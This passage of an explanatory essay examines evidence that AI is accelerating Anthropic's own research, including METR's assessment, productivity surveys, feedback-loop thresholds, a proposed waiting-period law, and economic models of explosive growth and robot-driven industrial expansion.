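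The index also consists of tasks that a computer can easily check, which are the easiest tasks for AI systems to train on. Anthropic's models now score near the top of many of the tests, which leaves little room to measure further gains. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' abilities are also getting harder to measure as they grow.

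Other evidence suggests a higher figure. Some growth rates rose further in the most recent data, and the index has sometimes understated how much new models changed real work.

### Twelve times the output, twice the progress

Anthropic's employees gave far higher estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, those using the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

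People judge their own speed badly. In an experiment that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them by 19%. METR (2026) reported in February that it could no longer run such experiments reliably, partly because many developers refused to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI. The developers who would gain most from AI were probably among those who refused, so the results would understate its value.

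Company surveys have other weaknesses. In May METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. Anthropic had also reported a fourfold productivity gain among staff using Claude Mythos Preview, without saying exactly what had quadrupled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that an outside party should run the surveys.

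Even if the twelvefold figure were accurate, the company as a whole might work only twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, making 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaving the rest unchanged halves the total time. The rest includes waiting for training runs and sharing scarce chips between competing experiments. If ten researchers each prepare an experiment in an hour instead of a day, but the chips can run only two experiments a day, the other eight have to wait.

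In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day to its shared codebase as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone should have more than doubled a researcher's output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree.

The eightfold increase in code is hard to explain. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each result needed a fixed mix of coding and other work. Even instant coding would then only double the number of results and the amount of code. Researchers who produce eight times as much code must be using it differently or writing more than they need. A commenter on Kwa's post suggested that teams may be trying out many more product ideas in code but finding good ones about as often as before.

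### What "twice as fast" means on a logarithmic scale

The 1.9 compares two slopes on an index, so it depends on the index's scale. Chess ratings, which are also logarithmic, show the difference this makes. Suppose a chess program starts level with a fixed opponent, gains 100 rating points in each of the first two years and gains 200 in the third. Ignoring draws, its record looks like this:

| End of year | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Games won |
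|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The program progressed twice as fast in the third year as in the second when measured in rating points, five times as fast in odds, and only about a quarter faster in games won.

Epoch's index works much like a chess rating, with benchmark questions in place of opponents. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines capability as e raised to the power of the index score. Under this definition, linear growth in the index means exponential growth in capability, and doubling the index's slope halves the time capability takes to double.

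This definition is mathematically convenient, but it doesn't measure how useful a model is. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, the recent trend on Anthropic's version is about 29 points a year. At that rate, capability as Cunningham and colleagues define it would grow about four-trillion-fold a year, though nobody thinks Anthropic's models became that much better at anything people want from them.

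### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues get round the problem of scale by asking what an extra point does for AI research. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any more human researchers or chips. In simplified form, their condition is

(return to research) × (research gain per point) × (points per unit of software progress) > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, much like r in the standard model. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. One unit of software progress multiplies efficiency by e, or about 2.7, and Epoch's data suggest that this adds about 6.5 points to the index. The gain per point must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

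A 1% improvement in software adds about 0.065 points to the index. If each point makes research 15% more productive, that improvement makes research about 1% more productive, which is just enough to keep software growing at a constant percentage rate. If each point raises productivity by more than 15%, the growth rate rises. The size of the unit doesn't affect this result. If Epoch counted in half-points, each would raise research productivity half as much, but software progress would produce twice as many of them.

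To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. They treat the fourfold gain from Anthropic's survey as the improvement since then. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, so each point was worth about 9%, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points.

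The reports of a twelvefold speed-up from October don't show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because they concern much stronger models. The reported speed-up had doubled in a few months. If that took three months, the index rose by about seven points over the same period at the recent pace, so each point raised the speed-up by about 10%. That is still below 15%, and the estimate relies on the answers METR considered very weak evidence.

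Both percentages are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, in which case the true figure is below 9%. But the threshold might also be too high. They list one estimate that software efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort still tripling, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, which a 9% gain would exceed. The threshold could also be too low, because research effort may now be growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing spent on AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster but software efficiency isn't, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold rises.

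The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing. Their calculation is decent evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself when coding agents first appeared, but much weaker evidence about late 2026.

Anthropic could have doubled its pace without reaching the threshold, because it was also hiring people and buying chips, and because adopting a good tool can raise the pace once without making it keep rising. Still, software progress may have sped up more than the overall pace did. Cunningham and colleagues use figures in which software progress used to add about 7 points a year to Epoch's index and growth in training compute added about 10. If the contribution from compute stayed the same while the total rose 1.9-fold, software progress must have become about three times as fast. This estimate is rough because it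 applies a speed-up measured on Anthropic's index to figures from Epoch's.

Some of that could be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. AI is especially good at tuning the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip, since a computer can time each version. But if those programs already use half of what the chip can deliver, perfecting them can at most double the speed. Progress then slows again unless AI also gets better at harder problems, such as designing new kinds of neural network.

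### Work without an answer key

Cunningham and colleagues also separate the narrow capabilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that people elsewhere in the economy would pay for, because progress on the narrow ones could speed up while the broad ones hardly change.

METR's assessment can't show whether that is happening at Anthropic, because it measured benchmark scores on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny says METR considers the link between those scores and broader abilities uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues find it plausible that AI agents will make measurable progress on algorithms while being less effective at finding major breakthroughs or giving models abilities that are harder to define, such as taste. But a narrow system could also improve broader abilities, for instance by discovering how to make models learn from far fewer examples.

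Published tests of AI research skills show uneven results. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but pass few tests of complex debugging. A single index score can hide such differences, so an extra point may not always correspond to the same amount of research.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, a sceptic about fast timelines, looks instead at data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the tasks AI completes at these companies are much shorter than benchmark trends suggest, and that the gap widened between June and October. He used little data from Anthropic because the company had not published enough.

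Anthropic's tests of individual research decisions are more favourable. In April, Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the models of 2025. A model that makes good individual decisions may still do mediocre research if it can't tell which of its results matter. Judgement may therefore be the next bottleneck after coding. If so, human researchers will remain necessary for longer than one would expect from the benchmark scores, though it is hard to estimate from the scores how much longer.

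### Why outsiders see jumps

Anthropic had several models that the public had never seen. METR's report calls three of them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and the company finished training them between July and October. Including the internal models makes it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, when the Mythos models appeared, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see that pattern. dprkay redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well.

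The timing of releases can hide an acceleration and then exaggerate it. Suppose a company's best internal model used to improve by 15 points a year, and the company released each model immediately. The pace then doubles to 30 points a year, but over the next 12 months the company starts delaying releases, until it holds each model back for six months. At the end of that year the internal model has gained 30 points, but the newest public one has gained only 15, so outsiders see no change of pace. If competition then pushes the company to eliminate the delay over the next six months, the public models gain another 30 points in that half-year. Outsiders would think the pace had quadrupled to 60 points a year, although inside the company it had been 30 for the whole 18 months.

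Even a fixed delay hides more progress as the pace increases. A three-month delay hides about four points of progress at 15 points a year and more than seven at 29 points a year.

Companies' public descriptions of their pace can also give outsiders an incomplete picture. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

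Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The danger he describes is real, but it doesn't explain why the public number had to be vaguer than the one in the private report, since a growth rate reveals much less than the methods behind it.

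The speed-up also surprised specialists. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### A threshold and a waiting period

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which the company meets if it either observes or expects such a speed-up. After reading the METR report, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't one of the investigators, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed this threshold. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis of its pace, including where it stood under the policy.

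Counting an expected speed-up makes sense when progress may be accelerating, because a company that waits for proof has less time to respond. But outsiders can't check the expectation, since Anthropic redacted the details of its forecasts from METR's report.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a law to slow the loop by making a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Outside testers would examine models, and the government could block risky training. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would bend regulation to suit the leading companies.

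The wait would set a deliberate minimum on the generation time, like the one-month minimum in the chip example. It would probably matter in practice, because Anthropic finished its three unreleased models only a month or two apart. But those models may not all count as "much stronger" than their predecessors, and a company could try to avoid the wait by making a series of smaller improvements. People and older models could also keep working on the successor during the wait.

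In the 17-month software scenario, the doublings eventually take two weeks each. If every doubling needed a new generation of models, and each generation took at least 60 days, the same nine doublings would take about 22 months. With a 90-day minimum, they would take about 29. Growth would then be exponential instead of accelerating towards infinity. It would still be extremely fast, at four to six doublings a year, but outside testers would have two or three months to study each model before it started work on the next.

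## A fully automated economy

If AI research sped up as much as the explosive scenarios suggest, the effect on production and daily life would depend on how much other work, such as building houses and harvesting crops, machines could take over. Economists usually study this by dividing production into tasks and asking what happens when productivity rises much faster in some than in others.

### When half the work becomes free

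In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones describe an economy as a long list of tasks, each done by people or by machines. In their main model the tasks are complements, so a hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs someone to change the dressings.

Suppose each unit of output needs an hour of thinking and an hour of physical work. A hundred workers, split equally, make 50 units an hour. If AI does all the thinking, all hundred can do physical work, and output doubles to 100. From then on, output grows only as fast as physical work becomes more productive.

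The change would take a few years if the labour needed for thinking fell gradually. In the table below, that labour halves each year, while physical work becomes 1% more productive.

| Year | Output | Growth during the year | Share of labour in physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 50% |
| 1 | 134 | 34% | 66% |
| 2 | 163 | 21% | 80% |
| 3 | 183 | 12% | 89% |
| 5 | 204 | 4% | 97% |
| 10 | 221 | 1.1% | 99.9% |

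The economy would boom for five years and then nearly stagnate, even though thinking kept getting cheaper at the same rate. Economists call the mechanism Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who noticed in the 1960s that slowly improving industries take up a growing share of spending.

The size of the boom depends on how strictly the tasks need one another, which the elasticity of substitution σ measures. If all tasks start out equally costly, a share s of them becomes free and the workers move to the rest, output rises by a factor of

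(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)).

If half the tasks are free, output doubles when σ is 0, quadruples when σ is 0.5 and rises about a thousandfold when σ is 0.9. Tasks are complements in all three cases, so knowing only that they are complements doesn't tell us much about how much cheap thinking could achieve.

Computing is a discouraging precedent. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Growth depends on whatever is "essential but hard to improve", such as power stations, which have improved only modestly over that time and can improve only so much further because of thermodynamic limits.

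Even automation that never stops can produce ordinary growth. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. People end up with almost nothing to do, but the few tasks they keep become so expensive that workers still earn about two thirds of all income, and growth settles at a steady rate.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) fitted a model of this kind to US data in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. They asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

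If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth in the model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, the model's output becomes infinite around 2060. Growth speeds up in both cases, but it explodes only when the last human tasks are automated.

Harm may come sooner. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damaging a single link can break a chain. An AI superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system long before it made anyone much richer.

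### When machines can do everything

If machines can do every task in production, the economy no longer needs workers to grow. Output becomes Y = AK, where K is the stock of machines and A is what a machine yields each year relative to its own value. If a share s of output goes into new machines and a share δ of the old ones wears out, the stock grows at the rate

(dK/dt)/K = sA − δ.

Today's buildings and equipment are worth about three years of output, so A is roughly one third. With a quarter of output reinvested and 5% of the stock wearing out each year, the formula gives growth of about 3%, close to the present pace. Removing people from production therefore isn't enough to make growth much faster. For the economy to double every year, the average machine would have to produce about three times its own value each year, or one and a half times if society reinvested half its output.

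Cheap robots might come much closer to that. 80,000 Hours reports models from Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each raise economic growth to 30% a year, doubling the economy every 2.6 years. A $10,000 robot that did $50,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in about ten weeks, though the value of its work would fall as robots became more common.

Growth becomes singular if machines also do all the research. Leaving out wear and tear, suppose that

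dK/dt = sAK and dA/dt = A^(1−β)K,

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in the software model. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dK/dA = sA^β, so K eventually grows in proportion to A^(1+β). Putting that back into the second equation gives

dA/dt ≈ sA²/(1 + β),

which is hyperbolic growth. Here diminishing returns can only delay the explosion, because the economy keeps building more researchers fast enough to overcome them. This is a much stronger result than the one for software on a fixed stock of chips, where everything depended on whether r was above 1.

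But the equations rely on the economy always being able to build more of whatever it needs. Aghion and colleagues expect natural laws to limit some physical tasks, however clever the machines are. If even one essential task stops improving and the economy can't expand it, growth slows as that task comes to dominate the economy. The mathematics doesn't determine how much richer the world would be by then.

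### Loops that feed one another

AI might also set off explosive growth before it can do everything. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine several feedback loops that other models treat separately. Better AI speeds up research on software and on chips, and progress in each helps the other. Better AI also raises output across the economy, which pays for more chips and more research.

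Feedback loops that are too weak to sustain growth on their own can produce explosive growth together. Suppose a 1% improvement in software lets AI improve software by a further 0.7%. That leads to another 0.49%, and the gains keep shrinking, for a total of about 3.3%. Now suppose the original 1% also leads to a 0.2% gain through better chips and another 0.2% through higher output and investment. Each 1% gain then leads to a further 1.1%, so the gains keep growing.

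In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that in the simplest version of their model, automating only 13% of the tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and 8% would double the ordinary growth rate. They explain that automating chip research matters much more than automating the production of goods, because progress in chips has been less subject to diminishing returns. In a rough simulation, full automation of software research plus 5% automation elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years.

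The 13% is so low partly because the model sets σ at exactly 1. At that value, rapid growth in the automated tasks can always make up for slow growth in the others, so the bottlenecks that Jones and Tonetti emphasise can't arise. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter, but show that an explosion can still happen if machines take over new tasks quickly enough. They also warn that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to explode.

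The loops also run at very different speeds, because better chips have to wait for new factories and better software doesn't. In the example above, the software loop would fade without the others, so progress would slow until the new factories opened. The loops' total strength determines whether growth can sustain itself, but the timing depends mostly on the slowest loop that growth needs.

### Looking for signs in the statistics

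An approaching growth explosion should leave traces in economic data. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) looked for them in the US economy. He reasoned that growth could explode only if information technology could substitute for labour, materials and other conventional inputs, since "the economy does not run on bits alone".

He first looked at what people buy. Across 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929, the goods whose prices fell fastest generally took a smaller share of spending, which is Baumol's pattern and the opposite of what a takeoff needs. He then proposed six tests of production. The forum thread *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises the results:

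| Expected near a singularity | Found in the US data |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth accelerates | It was slowing |
| Wage growth accelerates | It was slowing |
| Capital goods become very cheap | Apart from computers, their prices fell slowly |
| The stock of capital grows faster than output | It was growing more slowly |
| Nearly all income goes to the owners of capital | Their share was rising, but would need about a century |
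| Information technology dominates the capital stock | Its share was rising, but would need over a century |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. His data predate today's AI models, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows similar indicators monthly. On 1 July 2026, it reported "no decisive evidence of transformation".

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimates that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade, according to Fortune (2026). He thinks earlier investment in AI is starting to raise productivity, but says it will take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend. If growth stayed at 2.7%, productivity would double in 26 years instead of 50, which would matter a great deal to living standards but would not be overnight progress.

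These tests would give limited warning of a physical takeoff that began in a small part of the economy. Suppose robot-run factories produce a thousandth of world output and double every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total growth stays below 4.5% for the first five years, when a good harvest or a recession could easily hide the difference. It reaches 8% in the seventh year, 19% in the ninth and 30% in the tenth. Economists watching total output would have about four years' notice, compared with ten if they counted the factories.

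### Robots that build robots

Forethought calls the physical version of the feedback loop an "industrial explosion". In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect it to begin with AI directing human workers, for example by coaching unskilled people through skilled jobs. They think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot-staffed factories using present physical technology could copy themselves, robots included, about once a year. Eventually, machines built atom by atom might copy themselves in days or weeks.

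The last estimate is the most speculative because it relies mainly on living things as proof that fast copying is possible. A fruit fly can reproduce in little more than a week, but it grows from food that other organisms have already made. A robot economy would have to build its own mines, power stations and chip factories.

Wartime production gives the yearly estimate some support. The United States made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 86,000 in 1943, so output doubled roughly every nine or ten months. 80,000 Hours suggests that today's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, might similarly be converted to make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year. However, wartime factories expanded by taking workers and materials from the rest of the economy, which grew much more slowly, and a whole economy can't expand that way.

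Energy limits the size of such an economy, but the limit is far above current use. The world uses about 20 terawatts, and roughly 5,000 times as much solar power reaches the Earth's surface. If energy use doubled every year along with output, it would reach that limit in a little over 12 years. 80,000 Hours cites a Forethought estimate that 5% of solar energy could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as the human body. Even starting from a billion robots, reaching that number would take about 17 years of yearly doubling.

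Energy also limits how fast the economy can grow. A solar panel typically takes about a year to generate the energy that went into making it. If all the power from existing panels went into making new ones, their number could double in roughly eight months, but that would leave nothing for running robots or making steel. An economy that doubles quickly would therefore need panels that take much less energy to make, or another source of power.

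Forethought expects energy to run short before raw materials do. That depends on finding substitutes for materials such as copper. Mines produce about 23 million tonnes of copper a year, and the US Geological Survey puts identified resources at 2.1 billion tonnes. If production doubled every year, those resources would be gone within seven years. Aluminium is far more plentiful and can replace copper in many uses, but a new mine of any kind typically takes more than fifteen years to go from discovery to production.

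Most delays in construction come from people and procedures. The typical US power project completed in 2023 had applied for its grid connection about five years earlier. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI took only 122 days to install 100,000 AI chips in a disused factory in Memphis, partly because it brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid. But the building already existed, and other companies had spent years developing the chips and turbines. Chan and colleagues warn that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if it has to wait for experiments, regulators and new supply chains for specialised materials.

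Doubling the economy in a year looks physically possible, but only if robots can do nearly all physical work and almost every mine, factory and power line is built much faster than it is now. Robin Hanson's extrapolation from the farming and industrial revolutions gives a doubling time of a month, which would require an entirely different kind of machinery.

### A year in which everything doubles

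In an economy that doubles every year, half of all factories, power stations and robots are less than a year old. Output grows 16-fold during a four-year presidential term, growth that would take 94 years at 3% a year. A power station that takes five years to plan and build opens in an economy 32 times as large as when planning began.

The effect of this growth on people would depend on what they own. A thousand dollars invested at the economy's growth rate would become a million in ten years. A pension that rose by 2% a year would still buy a little more of most things, but its share of total output would shrink by a factor of more than 800 over the same period. Land in a good location, or an hour of another person's company, might become unaffordable for anyone whose income hadn't kept up.

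Much of daily life would change far less. Children would still need years to learn to read, and friendships would take as long to form as they do now. If the new factories were built in deserts, a quiet street might look the same for a while, except for the goods being delivered.

Politics would suffer most from the difference in pace. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the technology and events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and the Cuban Missile Crisis 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real 13-day crisis, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe the same century at its normal pace, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, to show that people don't speed up along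 with their technology.

Growth at this rate would count as an overnight transformation for most institutions, even though it is exponential and statisticians could report each quarter's 19% increase on time. If a parliament needed two years to pass a law, the economy would quadruple before the law took effect.

### A few years or several decades

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century's worth of technological progress is likely to happen in less than a decade. They estimate that the research effort of AI systems is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. Once AI's effort matches that of all human researchers, total research effort would grow at close to AI's rate. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, to speed up less.

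Their forecast concerns inventions, and raising output takes more than inventions. If output did keep up, it would fit a century of 3% growth into ten years, growing about 34% a year and doubling every 2.3 years. That is somewhat faster than the growth the $10,000 robots would produce, so technology could easily advance as fast as they forecast while the economy grew more slowly.

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and he expected takeoff to be slow in this sense. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI capable of transforming the world, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already extremely valuable, so economic growth should speed up noticeably before it becomes explosive.

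Growth that Christiano calls slow would still be fast by historical standards. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. The US economy grew almost that fast, by about 18% a year, from 1941 to 1943, as the country mobilized for total war. In the example of robot factories that start at a thousandth of the economy, output completes its first four-year doubling shortly after the tenth year, so even a yearly doubling of robots fits Christiano's description.

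The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that output is a poor guide to danger, because an AI company could lose control of a powerful system, or gain enormous power from it, before the system visibly affected the economy. He has a good point about takeover risks, but Christiano's measure is more useful for judging how quickly ordinary life would change.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the change to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and the slow process of people and organisations learning to use those products. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners redesigned the whole factory around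 many small motors and retrained the workers.

They also discount the fast spread of chatbots. A 2024 survey found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect adoption to stay slow where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals, because regulators and users will rightly demand evidence.

The precedent is strong as long as people have to do the redesigning. Unlike an electric motor, however, a capable AI could plan a new factory. 80,000 Hours argues that digital workers would spread faster than earlier technologies because they could step into existing jobs. New companies could also be built around AI without waiting for old ones to adapt. But a company run entirely by AI would still sell to customers, borrow from banks and answer to courts, all of which move at human speed.

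| Forecast | Pace | Approximate doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075 | 28 years |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | decades for AI to spread through the economy | no figure given |
| Christiano | a fast but visible acceleration | four years, before the first one-year doubling |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | a century of technology in under ten years | 2.3 years, if output keeps up |
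| Davidson and Hadshar | robot factories that copy themselves | one year |

Some economists expect even less than the top row. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) cites Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add a total of less than 2% to US output over ten years, while others think growth above 30% a year is plausible. The gap comes mostly from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu estimates the effect of a tool that helps with some tasks, while the higher forecasts are for machines that replace workers in nearly all tasks.

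Cheap, capable robots would do more than further gains in intelligence to move the world from the upper rows to the lower ones. Without them, the most likely outcome is something like the boom in the first table, in which the work AI can do becomes cheap within a few years and everything else then limits the pace of progress.

### Permission to build

People can also refuse new construction. In November 2026, voters in several US communities sided against data centres in local ballot measures. Opponents commonly worry about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. xAI's turbines in Memphis had drawn complaints about pollution, so the methods that speed up construction can also make it unpopular.

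Local votes against data centres may relocate more of them than they stop, since a company can look for a site in the next county or another country. But an industry that doubles every year has to find as many new sites each year as it has found in all previous years combined. Refusals that hardly matter at first could become a serious obstacle after five or six doublings, when the easy sites have gone and many more people live next to a data centre.

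Governments could also reserve some work for people, such as judging court cases or approving medicines. If the law reserved 5% of tasks and machines made all the others free, the earlier formula implies that output could rise at most 20-fold when σ is 0, or 400-fold when it is 0.5. Such a law would rule out infinite growth, but an economy doubling every year could still grow for more than four years before reaching the lower limit, and almost nine before reaching the higher one.

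Cunningham and colleagues likewise think political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow the use of AI even if the technical conditions for an acceleration were met. But a country that held back would risk falling behind a rival that didn't, and 80,000 Hours expects the financial and military incentives to automate to be enormous. Residents of a town that voted to keep out a data centre would still have to compete with whatever data centres elsewhere produced.
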